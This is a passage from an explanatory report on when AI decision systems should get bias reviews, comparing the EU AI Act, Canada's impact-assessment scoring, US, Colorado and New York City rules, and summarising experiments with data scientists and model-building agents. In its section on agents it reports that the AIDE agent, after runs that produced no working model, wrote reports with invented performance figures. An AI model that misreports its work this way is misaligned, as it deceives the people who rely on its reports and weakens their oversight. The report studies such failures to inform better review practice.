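Article 14 concerns decision oversight and requires the provider to design the system so that a person can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop it. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* explains that the people overseeing the system need competence, training and authority. In a checklist on human intervention (EDPS, 2026), the EU's data protection supervisor recommends more formal and robust oversight where the risk is high and allows lighter arrangements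 elsewhere.

Article 27 requires some deployers (the organisations that use a system) to assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before first use. They must identify who could suffer harm and plan the oversight and complaints procedures. This duty applies to public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. A private employer that buys a hiring tool usually does not have this duty, even though hiring is on the high-risk list.

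None of these high-risk duties applies yet, so there is no compliance record from which to judge how often providers will use the exemption. Amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026 moved the start for Annex III uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reported. For AI in regulated products, the duties now start on 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Most systems already on the market will be covered only if their design later changes significantly. The European Commission has also issued draft guidelines on classifying systems, according to Paul Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

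The amendments also widened the legal basis for using sensitive personal data when strictly necessary to detect and reduce bias, as IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI* describes. This matters because a reviewer can't compare groups without knowing, or at least estimating, who belongs to them.

### What the draft bias standard would add

The Act largely leaves testing methods to technical standards. Napolitano (2026) reports in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What "Fair" Means* that the first of these standards, on quality management, gained official recognition on 14 October 2026. The standard on bias, prEN 18283, is still a draft and opened for public comment the same month.

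Under the draft, a provider would first identify the groups at risk, starting from the grounds of discrimination in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. It would then choose a fairness measure for each risk, justify the choice, and set the largest acceptable error before testing. It would record all of this in a "bias profile" in the system's technical documentation. Setting the limit first stops a provider from seeing the result and then deciding it is good enough.

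The draft also requires the provider to show that its system is acceptable. A small sample can let a real gap pass an ordinary test, but under the draft it would count against the provider. Suppose the provider must show that the gap in error rates between two groups is below five percentage points. With 100 cases per group, even if both groups had an observed error rate of 10%, the true gap could still be about seven points at 95% confidence. The provider would have to collect more cases or find other evidence.

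Testing would be compulsory for the data and the system's output but only recommended for real-world outcomes. A lender could therefore test its model's recommendations thoroughly and never check whether officers' overrides favour one group. Napolitano also objects that only providers and the authorities would see the bias profile, so rejected applicants could not find out which fairness measure the provider chose or how large a gap it accepted.

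### Canada's scored questionnaire

Canada uses an assessment score instead of a list. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making took effect in 2019 and covers federal systems that make or support decisions about clients. The government's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* confirms that a system stays in scope even if an officer makes the final decision, so a department can't avoid the assessment by adding a person at the end.

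Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the department responsible for a system answers 65 risk questions, worth up to 169 points, and 41 mitigation questions, worth up to 77. The risk score, as a percentage of the maximum, puts the system in one of four impact levels. If the department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, it can deduct 15% from the risk score. The table combines this scoring with the requirements in the 2023 text of the Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

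| Level | Share of maximum score | Peer review | Who makes the decision | Approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | None | The system may decide alone | None |
| II | 26–50% | At least one expert | The system may decide alone | None |
| III | 51–75% | At least one expert | A person | Deputy head of the department |
| IV | 76–100% | At least two experts | A person | Treasury Board |

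A Level II system therefore gets a project review but needs no decision oversight, while Levels III and IV need both. The deduction can change a project's level if its score is near a boundary. For example, a project with 49 risk points scores 29%, which is Level II. With enough mitigation points, its score drops to just under 25%, which is Level I, and it no longer needs the peer review that could have checked whether the mitigation existed.

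Two published forms from Employment and Social Development Canada show how the scoring works. Both concern models that sort old unemployment-insurance claims by whether recalculating them would change the benefit, so that staff can close the claims where it would not. The same official completed both forms, using successive versions of the questionnaire. The first *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* scored 27 points and the second scored 30.

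| | First form | Second form |
|---|---|---|
| Intense public scrutiny or frequent litigation | 3 | 0 |
| System's part in the decision | 3 | 2 |
| Connection to other IT systems | 0 | 4 |
| Questions added in the newer version | – | 3 |
| All other answers | 21 | 21 |
| Total | 27 | 30 |
| Impact level | II | I |
| Peer review | Required | None |

The higher score produced the lower level because levels depend on percentages, and the newer version had a higher maximum. One past edition of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's tool had a maximum of 126 points, and if the second form used it, its 30 points came to just under 24%. Answering "yes" about public scrutiny, as on the first form, would have added three points and raised the score to 26%, enough to require a peer review. The official may have had good reason to change the answer, but whether experts looked at the model probably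 depended on one person's opinion about a question that had little to do with bias.

A reviewer would have had questions about both forms. On the first form, the department reported that the model identifies "no change" claims with 90% accuracy, and that only about 10% of claims would change. Closing every claim without looking at it would also be right about 90% of the time, so these figures do not show that the model works. On both forms, the department answered that it had not done a Gender-based Analysis Plus of the data, the government's standard check for effects on different groups. The stakes were fairly low, however, as the loss from a wrongly closed claim was given on the first form as $300 (median) or $900 (average).

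Under the instructions, a department that doesn't know the answer to a question should choose the lowest-scoring option. Teams first complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase, when they know least about the project, so gaps in their knowledge lower the score and make a review less likely. A second assessment before launch partly corrects this, since the team should know more by then. Departments must also update the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change.

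Peer reviewers first check the department's score. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* tells them to stop if they find discrepancies that require a new assessment, and to resume only once the department has dealt with them. This is a useful check on self-scoring, but it applies only from Level II upwards, so reviewers never see a project that a department has wrongly scored at Level I.

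The guide suggests allowing one to three months for a review. At the invented lender's costs, a one-month delay would make a review worthwhile only if the chance of a problem exceeded about 24%, and a three-month delay would raise that threshold to about 60%. The delay may be much shorter than the review if the team plans for it and keeps working. The department must publish the review or a summary before launch, but it can reject the reviewers' recommendations if it gives a reason.

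The trigger does lead to reviews. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada's *CIMM* (2023), a reply to a parliamentary question, listed seven assessments the department had published, including those of Level II systems for visas and spousal applications. The Government of Canada's *Peer review of the International Experience Canada Work Permit eligibility model* describes a review of a model that can automatically approve the eligibility part of routine work-permit applications. Data scientists from another department checked the assessment, the quality of the system and the remaining risk. These records don't show how many projects should have had a review but didn't.

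Departments may also struggle to tell whether they have done enough. Ashley Casovan, who worked on the directive, told Canadian parliamentarians that people looked for the standard they had to meet but no one had developed it, according to openparliament.ca.

### Triggers based on the decision's effect

Some rules use a decision's effect on a person as the trigger, rather than a list or a score. The White House's Office of Management and Budget issued one such rule, memorandum M-25-21, to US federal agencies in April 2025. Under the memo, a use of AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision with legal, binding or otherwise significant effects on rights or safety. The memo also lists uses that agencies should presume to be high-impact, though an agency can decide that a particular use is not.

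For high-impact uses, the memo set minimum practices and gave agencies a year to adopt them. Agencies must:

- test the system before deployment
- write an impact assessment, with a review by someone in the agency who did not work on the system
- monitor its performance and possible harms
- train the people who operate it
- provide human oversight and a way to appeal
- seek feedback from users and the public

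An agency that can't comply must stop using the system, unless its chief AI officer grants a written waiver. An agency could argue that a risk score isn't the "principal basis" for a decision because it is only one of several things a caseworker considers, even if caseworkers rarely depart from it.

Colorado's new law has a similar trigger but requires a very different kind of review. It replaces a broad AI law that the state passed in 2024 and that never took effect. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, the company xAI sued to block the original law, the US Justice Department moved to intervene, and the state's attorney general agreed to delay enforcement. The governor signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026).

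The replacement covers technology that processes personal data and "materially influences" a consequential decision. It drops the duty to take reasonable care to avoid discrimination. Companies no longer have to set up risk-management programmes (EPIC, *Colorado legislature again amends landmark AI law*) or write annual impact assessments. Instead, they must tell people about the technology, explain unfavourable outcomes, let people correct their data and offer meaningful human review (Consumer Finance Monitor, *Colorado rewrites its landmark AI law*, 2026).

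Colorado has thus moved from reviewing projects to overseeing individual decisions. A rejected loan applicant can ask a person to review the decision, but the reviewer sees only that case, not the totals for each group. Even if someone collected the appeals, they would show any pattern incompletely, because some people with a good case don't appeal.

Microsoft requires employees across the company to report a project for review as what it calls a sensitive use if its foreseeable use or misuse could affect someone's legal position or life opportunities, cause physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. A loan or hiring model would meet the first criterion. A central team assesses the report and can set conditions on the project. Meta also sorts projects with a questionnaire.

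In its 2024 transparency report, Microsoft counted more than 900 submissions since 2019, almost 300 of them in 2023. So employees use the process and its workload grew, but the counts don't show how many submissions concerned bias, how often a review changed the product, or how many qualifying projects no one reported.

### New York's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 is more useful as evidence because outsiders have examined whether its trigger works. The city has enforced the law since July 2023. Employers that use software to substantially assist or replace human judgement in hiring and promotion must get an independent bias audit every year, post the results and notify candidates, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

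The audit compares selection rates by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The law requires an audit for an employer to use the tool, but sets no pass mark. An employer whose tool has a selection-rate ratio of 0.5 can comply by publishing that figure, although it may still face a claim under other discrimination law. The city's rules also let auditors leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, where chance can most easily hide a gap.

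Few employers appear to have posted audit reports or notices to candidates. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that 155 students checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 reports and 13 notices. An employer without a report may use no such software, may believe the law doesn't cover its software, or may be breaking the law. The students could not tell which, because the law lets employers decide whether it covers their tools. The share of employers who broke the law could therefore be anywhere from small to very large.

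In a December 2025 audit, the state comptroller, New York's chief auditor, called the city's enforcement of the law "ineffective" and criticised its handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the auditors found 17 possible violations across 32 companies where the city's enforcement agency had found one. The sample is too small to support an estimate for the whole city, but it shows that the agency missed problems in companies it had already examined.

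The agency found violations especially hard to identify when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit, according to the comptroller's newsletter, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted. Applicants often don't know that software screened them, so complaints can't work well as a trigger.

### Which risk factors the rules use

The table compares the factors that bring a system under each rule or require a new assessment. A dash means the factor is not a stated trigger.

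| Risk factor | EU AI Act | Canada | US memo M-25-21 | Colorado (2027) | Microsoft | New York City |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain | Listed uses and regulated products | Federal decisions about clients | Listed uses presumed high-impact | Consequential decisions | – | Hiring and promotion |
| Severity | Exemption if no significant risk | Scored | Significant effect on rights or safety | Part of "consequential" | Effect on life opportunities, injury or rights | – |
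| Reversibility | Only when the Commission revises the list | Scored | – | – | – | – |
| Scale | Only when the Commission revises the list | Affects how often teams reassess | – | – | – | – |
| Degree of automation | Exemption for minor or preparatory work | Scored | "Principal basis" | "Materially influences" | – | Substantially assists or replaces judgement |
| Protected attributes or proxies | Profiling cancels the exemption | Asks how the system uses protected attributes | – | – | – | Audit measures sex and race, but they are not a trigger |
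| Novelty | – | Need for new legal authority | – | – | – | – |
| Change since the last review | Substantial modification | New functions or scope | Agency's own schedule | – | New uses | Yearly audit regardless of change |

Most of these triggers depend on the domain, the severity of the effect and the degree of automation. These factors mainly help estimate B in the break-even rule, the loss from an undetected problem, and give little information about p, the chance that there is one. Proxies, novelty and recent changes would be better evidence of p, but few of the rules use them. For example, Local Law 144 treats a hiring tool with five clean audits the same as a new one trained on a single manager's past ratings.

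None of the rules uses a measured gap between groups as its initial trigger. There is nothing to measure at that point. A rule could still require an early review based on the system's purpose, and another if testing or monitoring finds a large gap. The draft EU standard comes close to this, because a provider must test against tolerances it set in advance.

Surprisingly, neither of the forms described above gives any points for volume, although Canada suggests reassessing a system more often if it handles many cases. A tool that screens 50 applicants a year can fall in the same category as one that screens five million, even though the second could cause far more harm and reviewing either project would take the same effort.

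### When builders classify their own projects

All of these rules depend, at least at first, on the organisation classifying its own work. An EU provider decides whether its system is exempt, and a Canadian department scores its own answers. World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* describes repeated revisions to Canada's questionnaire and scoring, but better questions don't remove the conflict of interest. A team that reports a high risk still gets more work and a later launch, while applicants may suffer most of the harm from a false answer.

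Outside checks often come too late or not at all. Napolitano notes that the EU does not require an external audit before release for most systems in employment, credit, education and welfare. Similarly, City & State New York (2026) reports that a state audit pointed to New York City's reliance on agencies to self-report their AI tools.

In September 2026 the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights proposed taking part of the decision away from developers. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), concludes that developers have too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems, and that these organisations are often less able to find or prevent harm. The committee's summary, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), explains that UK law applies mainly once an organisation is using a system, and that regulators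 can't test or block a system before its release.

The committee wants a new law with several levels of risk, an independent regulator, and prior approval for systems that pose a high risk to human rights. Everyone in the supply chain would also have to look for and prevent unacceptable risks, to a degree that depends on their role. The committee suggests the EU's Act as a starting point for these duties (Rijo, 2026, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*). It also concluded that having a "human in the loop" does not by itself amount to meaningful human involvement.

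These are recommendations to the government. The committee drew on more than 70 written submissions and ten hearings, which are good evidence of gaps in the law but can't show how much harm prior approval would prevent. An approval system would also have to identify the high-risk projects. If developers apply only when they think their system is high-risk, the regulator will not see the high-risk systems they misclassify as low-risk.

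There is a reasonable case for letting builders make the first classification. They already know what the system is for, where the data came from and what has changed, while an outsider would need time to find out. They can also classify a project on its first day, before a bad target becomes hard to change. A regulator that had to study every project before classifying it would spend most of its time on harmless ones.

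Self-classification also leaves a record that an inspector can check against the software. A provider that has written "this system does not profile people" may find it harder to plead ignorance later. This helps only if someone checks. Suppose avoiding a review saves the lender $37,000, and a regulator audits one in ten projects declared exempt. Even if every audit exposes a false declaration, the penalty must exceed $370,000 to make honesty cheaper. The maximum is $20,000 per violation in Colorado, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, and $1,500 in New York City, though repeated violations can add up.

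Auditors should randomly sample the projects declared low-risk, because complaints and existing reviews provide little information about them. A full review of each sampled project would be wasteful, since only two of the 74 projects that the lender's middle trigger left unflagged had a problem. Checking the answers on the form would take much less work and would show how often teams understate the risk. Canada could do this by sending some Level I forms to the experts who already check scores at the higher levels.

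## Experiments with people and agents who build models

Canada requires a first assessment at the start of the design phase, while New York City requires an audit of a finished tool. Experiments can help choose between early and late checks. Researchers ask several people to build the same model, vary the warnings, data or instructions they receive, and compare the results. Four of the experiments below did this with people and one with AI agents. None involved a real release, and participants got help from software or written material, never from a human reviewer.

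### Early and late warnings

Data scientists often work in notebooks, documents in which they write code, run it a piece at a time and see the results. Retrograde is an add-on that tracks the data in a notebook and displays a warning when it detects a possible fairness problem. *JupyterLab in Retrograde* (Harrison, Bryson and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the timing of the warnings matters. The researchers paid 51 people $80 each to spend about two hours building a model that would approve or reject loans without human involvement. Nearly all had a degree or job in a programming-related field.

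Seventeen participants got warnings throughout, 17 got them all near the end, when choosing a final model, and 17 got none. The warnings covered five things:

- columns, such as race, that a lender may not be allowed to use
- missing values that were more common in some groups than in others
- possible proxies for a protected attribute
- differences between groups in the model's error rates
- small changes to an applicant's details that would reverse the decision

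Each warning appeared as an orange bubble at the side of the screen. Participants could ignore it, so it was not a gate.

The researchers invented the loan data and built problems into it. In it, a past lender had approved 60% of white applicants but only 13% of Black applicants, a selection-rate ratio of about 0.22. The lender's rule did not use race directly, but race affected applicants' incomes, postcodes and loan types. Many women with approved loans had no income recorded, so anyone who deleted incomplete records would lose many of the examples of women who were approved.

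| | Warnings throughout | Warnings at the end | No warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final model used race or gender | 5 of 17 | 11 of 17 | 12 of 17 |
| Final model used postcode | 8 of 17 | 11 of 17 | 9 of 17 |
| Deleted incomplete records | 11 of 17 | 13 of 17 | 15 of 17 |
| Filled in missing values | 8 of 17 | 6 of 17 | 5 of 17 |
| Average spread of F1 scores across racial groups | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
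| Uncomfortable with real-world use of their model | 65% | 76% | 47% |

The clearest difference was in the use of race and gender. People who saw the warnings at the end kept these columns almost as often as people who saw none. They could still have removed the columns, but by then they had cleaned the data and trained models with them.

Participants without early warnings tended to start with as much data as possible and put off deciding what belonged in the model. These provisional choices then became permanent. One person admitted that a model using race and sex couldn't be exactly fair, but submitted it anyway. Another did not fully consider the warnings because "they only popped up at the end".

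Recognizing the problem did not always lead people to remove the columns. In the survey, 10 people in the early group, 8 in the late group and 7 in the group without warnings described using race or gender as problematic. The groups differed much more in how many people removed the columns.

Harrison and colleagues ran no statistical comparisons between the groups because groups of 17 gave them too little statistical power. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small counts, gives about an 8% chance of a difference at least as large as 5 against 11 if timing had no effect. The result is suggestive, but a larger study could easily find a smaller effect.

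The F1 results say less about timing. F1 combines precision, the share of the model's approvals that are correct, with recall, the share of the people it should approve that it does approve. The formula is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The invented lender from the first section approves 450 people in group A, of whom 420 would repay, so its precision is 93%. It approves 420 of that group's 480 good borrowers, so its recall is 87.5% and its F1 score is about 0.90. In group B, precision is 90%, recall is 75% and F1 is about 0.82. The spread is the highest group F1 score minus the lowest, which is about 0.085 here.

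The median F1 spread was 0.22 in both groups that received warnings and 0.31 in the group that didn't. Both warned groups saw the report on error rates at roughly the same time, since nobody can measure a model's errors before it exists. The smaller spread is therefore better evidence for showing people results by group than for showing them anything early. None of the 34 people without early warnings calculated error rates by group on their own.

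The improvement also depended on the measure. The average spread in false positive rates was 0.15 or 0.16 in all three groups.

A more serious problem is that the models learned to predict the lender's past approvals, and the F1 scores measured how well they did so. A model could therefore have equal F1 scores for every race and still reproduce an unfair lending policy. None of the five warnings was about the choice to predict past approvals, but one participant questioned it, asking whether racist individuals might have produced much of the training data. A human reviewer could have raised the same question before anyone wrote code.

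A shorter experiment also supports warning people while they choose a model's inputs. In *Eliciting fairness via micro-ethics embedded interfaces for machine learning workflows* (2026), 34 people spent 10 minutes building models from US mortgage records with a no-code tool. One version displayed a notice when they selected race, gender or ethnicity, and later showed charts explaining the trained model. The other showed only performance measures.

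People with the notices and charts used significantly fewer sensitive attributes. Their models also had smaller equal-opportunity gaps (12.5 percentage points for the invented lender). An equal-opportunity gap is the difference between groups in the share of suitable applicants the model approves. Ratings of the tool's usability did not differ significantly.

The abstract gives no effect sizes. The notices and charts appeared together, so either could have caused the improvement. A choice made minutes earlier is also much easier to reverse than one a team has built on for months.

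Learning about bias after a model is trained can still lead people to rework it. Dong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Behavior Change Interventions for Responsible Data Science*, gave six experienced data scientists Aequitas, a toolkit that measures a trained model's errors by group. In an earlier session without it, none of the six had checked for bias or gone back to change the data or model settings after seeing results. With the toolkit, all six did both, and one called it a "forcing function".

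The two results may differ because Dong and colleagues asked participants to use the toolkit, while Retrograde's late warnings were optional and arrived near the end of a long task. A late review may therefore work if the team must deal with its findings and has time to do so. An early check on inputs still leaves the team with less work to undo.

### Checking data before building a model

A team can also check its data before anyone trains a model. *Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020) tested how much the data matters by having about 400 engineers write programs to predict people's scores on a mathematics test from details in a job application. Most were taking a university machine-learning course, where the task was graded homework, and 60 were freelancers. Each program made predictions for 20,000 people whose real scores the researchers knew.

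The researchers randomly assigned the engineers to four groups. One group received training data from a representative sample of people, and the other three received data from a skewed sample. Of those three, one got no extra help, one got a reminder that algorithms can be biased, and one got the reminder and a short, plain-language paper on correcting skewed samples. In their registered plan for the trial, also titled *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill and Dell'Acqua (2019) described the skewed sample as biased against women.

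They also varied the incentives within each group. Students faced one of two pass marks and could earn one of two amounts of extra credit for the same improvement in accuracy. The researchers tested the finished programs for bias by submitting pairs of candidates who differed only in gender and comparing the predictions.

| What engineers received | Main result | Reported size |
|---|---|---|
| Representative data | Less biased predictions | One-third of the benefit came through greater effort and response to incentives |
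| Skewed data and a reminder | More accurate predictions, but mainly through less variance | Not given in the summary |
| Skewed data, a reminder and technical advice | Less bias among those who understood the advice, but worse programs overall than with the reminder alone | Not given in the summary |
| Stronger incentives | Larger effect on engineers with representative data | Not given in the summary |

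Most of the bias in the predictions came from the skewed data. Engineers with better data also spent more hours on the task and responded more to incentives, probably because an extra hour of work achieved more. For example, if better data reduced an error by 12 points, about 8 would come from the data itself and 4 from the engineers' response to it.

This is a good reason to check data before modelling starts. Pressing a team to work harder may achieve little if its data is badly skewed, while fixing the data first can make the later work more productive. A manager who counts only the direct effect of better data will underestimate how much an early data review could help.

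But Cowgill and colleagues compared two ready-made datasets, not a reviewed project with an unreviewed one. A review would bring the same benefit only if the reviewers noticed the skew and the team could obtain better data or correct for it. For the break-even rule, the experiment helps estimate B, the loss from an undetected problem, but not s, the chance that reviewers find it.

It also tested only one kind of bad data, a skewed sample. The test scores were an objective measure of what the engineers had to predict. This resembles the case of the lender whose phone app reaches too few older customers, not the one whose branch staff recorded late payments unfairly.

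Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that engineers who were women, belonged to minorities or scored low on a test of implicit gender bias wrote less biased programs. But only about 5% of the engineers were Black or Latino, so the experiment provides little evidence about those groups.

Mixing male and female engineers still helped. Two men's prediction errors were more likely to be correlated than a man's and a woman's, so averaging predictions from a man's and a woman's programs cancelled more of the errors. A reviewer who thinks differently from the builder might help for the same reason, but the experiment combined predictions and did not ask people to review each other's work.

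### Reminders, stories and practical tools

A reminder is the quickest check an organisation can add, since it takes only a few seconds. Cowgill and colleagues found that reminders improved accuracy, but mostly by reducing variance (the scatter in predictions) rather than bias (the tendency to be wrong in one direction). Suppose half the programs predict women's scores 2 points too low and half predict them 18 points too low. A reminder that moved them all to 10 points too low would reduce the scatter but leave the average error unchanged.

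Dong and colleagues tested a stronger form of reminder, a short story about unfair treatment. Of their 12 data scientists, all with at least five years' experience, six read a story and six used Aequitas. All 12 had first done a similar task without help, at least 24 hours earlier. One task concerned loan risk and the other predicted income to help allocate housing benefits. The story for the loan task described women who would have received unfair offers compared with similar men.

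The researchers counted how many of 12 responsible practices each person followed, such as examining data by group or comparing different models. They measured fairness by comparing the false discovery rate, the share of a model's positive predictions that are wrong, between groups. A ratio of 2 means that positive predictions are wrong twice as often for the disadvantaged group, and a ratio of 1 means the rates are equal. For the invented lender, 6.7% of approvals in group A and 10% in group B go to people who would default, so the ratio is 1.5.

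| Average result | Story group, first session | After reading the story | Aequitas group, first session | With Aequitas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible practices, out of 12 | 2.8 | 5.7 | 3.7 | 8.2 |
| Ratio of false discovery rates | 2.05 | 1.65 | 2.45 | 1.18 |
| Accuracy | 59% | 60% | 61% | 58% |
| Mental demand, out of 7 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| Effort, out of 7 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 1.0 | 2.8 |

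After reading the story, four of the six people checked for bias, which none had done before. The fairness ratio improved, but by little enough that it could be due to chance. Aequitas brought the ratio much closer to 1 and made the task more demanding, but not more frustrating.

The size of these effects is uncertain for several reasons. Everyone worked without help first, so practice could explain part of the improvement. Aequitas is a toolkit for checking bias, which is on the list of responsible practices, so using it raised the score almost automatically. All three women were in the story group and said they could relate to the people in the story, so a group of men might have responded less.

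The study also does not establish that improving fairness left accuracy unharmed. Average accuracy fell by three percentage points with Aequitas. The difference was not statistically significant, but with six people per group, Dong and colleagues had only a 17% chance of detecting a medium-sized change. A lender would want a better estimate before assuming that a fairer model is just as accurate.

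Technical advice can fail even when it is correct. In Cowgill and colleagues' experiment, engineers who understood the advice on skewed samples reduced bias, but most didn't understand it. On average, engineers given the advice did worse than those given only a reminder. An organisation that hands out a guide should therefore check whether people can apply it, or have someone help them.

People in the Retrograde study wanted that sort of help. Many participants who saw the warning about race early took the obvious step of removing the column. The warning about proxies was harder to act on, because removing the postcode could reduce accuracy and still leave much of the same information in income and loan type. Eight people with early warnings still used the postcode, as did nine with no warnings.

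One participant removed the length of the loan as a possible proxy but kept its size, because it seemed hard to judge an application without knowing the amount. That may have been sensible, but the participant had little basis for the choice, and the software didn't provide much. Harrison and colleagues deliberately gave few recommendations because the right response depends on the context. A human reviewer who knows lending could ask why a variable predicts approval and whether the lender needs it, which a warning can't do.

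These findings suggest using software to calculate differences between groups and having people decide what to do about them. An automatic rule could also block the simplest mistakes. Five of the 17 participants who were warned early still submitted a model that used race or gender, and a lender could block the release of any model that uses those columns. The lender would still need the columns for testing, as Retrograde did to calculate error rates by group.

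### Agents that build models

AI agents can now do much of this work. A model-building agent uses a language model to write code, runs the code, and tries to improve it based on the result. In *Be Fair! Can Machine Learning Engineering Agents Adhere to Fairness Constraints?*, Richter, Stoyanovich and Schelter (2026) tested two of these agents, AIDE and Amazon's MLZero.

Each agent had to build a model that distinguishes malignant from benign skin lesions in photographs. It received more than 17,000 training images, many with information on skin tone. The researchers tested the models on 656 separate images, balanced between light and dark skin.

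The researchers used four sets of instructions, each more detailed than the last, to imitate users with different levels of expertise. Each agent ran seven times with each set, for a total of 28 runs per agent. They also inspected the code.

| Instructions | What AIDE's code did | What MLZero's code did |
|---|---|---|
| Build a classifier | Ignored skin tone | Used skin tone as an input in about half the runs, without a fairness correction |
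| Also be fair towards skin tone | Ignored skin tone | Used it as an input and rebalanced the diagnoses, but not the skin tones |
| Also minimise the accuracy gap between skin tones | Measured the gap and tried to reduce it in 3 of 7 runs | Much the same as above, though 2 of 7 runs reported accuracy by group |
| Also consider specific correction methods | Measured the gap and tried to reduce it in all 7 runs | Gave skin-tone groups different weights in 2 of 7 runs |

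More detailed instructions changed the code but did not make the models fairer. The measure of accuracy was AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen malignant lesion higher than a randomly chosen benign one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. All the agents' models had AUCs at least 0.10 below that of a dermatologist panel's decisions. They were also less accurate and less fair than models built with code written by experts.

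The agents often tried to correct unfairness by reweighting, which gives images from some groups more influence during training. This did not help much because the models were often little better than guessing on images of the darkest skin.

A reviewer also needs to look at each group's accuracy, since a model can have a small gap between groups and still perform poorly for both. For example, a model with AUCs of 0.55 and 0.52 has a gap of only 0.03, but a model with AUCs of 0.85 and 0.75 would serve both groups better, even though its gap is 0.10.

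The human-written code had two advantages that a reviewer could look for. It used both overall accuracy and the gap between skin tones to choose which version of a model to keep. Two of its three variants also cleaned the training data further. One of these, which removed duplicate and noisy images, was much fairer than any of the agents' models.

Because of a bug in how AIDE launched programs, some early runs ended without producing a working model, but the agent still wrote reports with invented performance figures. Richter and colleagues fixed the bug, but a reviewer who read only the report could have approved a model that never ran. Reviewers should run an agent's code themselves and test the model on data the agent has not seen.

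These results are a poor guide to what agents can do now. AIDE ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o4-mini, and MLZero ran on GPT-4.1. All three language models date from April 2025, and much stronger ones now exist. The study also covered a single task and had only seven runs for each set of instructions, and results varied widely between runs.

Stronger models would probably make fewer coding errors and follow detailed instructions better. It is less clear whether they would look for unfairness without being asked. The simplest set of instructions tests this, and it may be the closest to what a doctor or loan manager would write without knowing what to ask for.

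Agents could also make reviews seem slower. Runs in the experiment had at most 20 steps of up to an hour each, so an agent could finish in less than a day. A review of two and a half weeks would take far longer than building the model. Under the break-even rule, though, the review's value depends on the cost of delaying the release and the chance of a problem, not on how long the model took to build. The chance of a problem may rise if nobody looks closely at the data while an agent works.

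### Testing the review itself

Early warnings, like the early meeting in the theory section, reduce the value of later reviews. Suppose the same lender adds warnings that halve the number of bad projects, from 10 in 100 to 5. The Retrograde study found a difference of roughly this size in the use of race and gender, though other problems might respond less to warnings.

The middle trigger would then send 4 bad projects and 19 sound ones to review. At the earlier costs, those reviews would gain about $52,000, down from $904,000, so they would barely be worth the delay. The lender would still be much better off overall because the warnings would prevent $2 million in losses.

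This assumes that the remaining problems are as serious and as easy to find as before. Warnings might remove the obvious problems and leave subtler ones, such as a badly chosen target. If so, the lender should change what its reviewers look for, because repeating the software's checks would find little.

None of these experiments randomly assigned projects to a human review board or to no review, then measured harm to people after release. By the sample-size formula given earlier, such a trial would need about 280 projects in each group if a board reduced the share of projects that cause serious unfairness from 10% to 4%.

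Limiting the trial to projects flagged by a trigger would reduce the number of projects needed. If almost 31% of flagged projects would cause harm without a review and about 12% with one, the trial would need around 75 projects in each group. One lender may not build that many even in several years, but a group of lenders could share a review board and introduce its reviews in a random order.

The lenders would also have to agree on how to measure harm. They could approve a small random sample of rejected applicants to learn how many good borrowers their models reject, and accept some extra defaults as part of the trial's cost.

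## Experiments with people who supervise a model's decisions

Once a model is in use, decision oversight depends on people who see its recommendations and can override them. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is based on the assumption that people can do this if the system is well designed. Researchers can test that assumption by giving people advice known to be biased and checking whether their final choices are less biased than the advice.

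In an early experiment of this kind, *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked people online to predict how risky it would be to release criminal defendants before trial. Some participants saw a computer's risk score, which made their predictions more accurate, but still less accurate than the score alone. They also used the score in ways that raised their risk estimates for Black defendants and lowered them for white ones.

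### Professionals with a fair or a biased model

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a similar test with 1,411 people who work in hiring or lending in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*). Each chose between two applicants 12 times. About a third chose unaided, a third had advice from a "generic" model, and a third from a "fair" one.

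The applicants were 528 members of the public who had already completed two tasks. In one, they added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. In the other, they received a loan of 100 points, which grew to 300, and decided how much to repay. The hiring professionals earned more if an applicant they chose had done more sums, and the lending professionals earned more if an applicant they chose had repaid more.

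The researchers trained the models to predict which applicants would score in the top 30%. Every model used age, education, income and an "interview" score from a questionnaire about motivation and self-confidence. The generic models also used gender and nationality, and they strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans.

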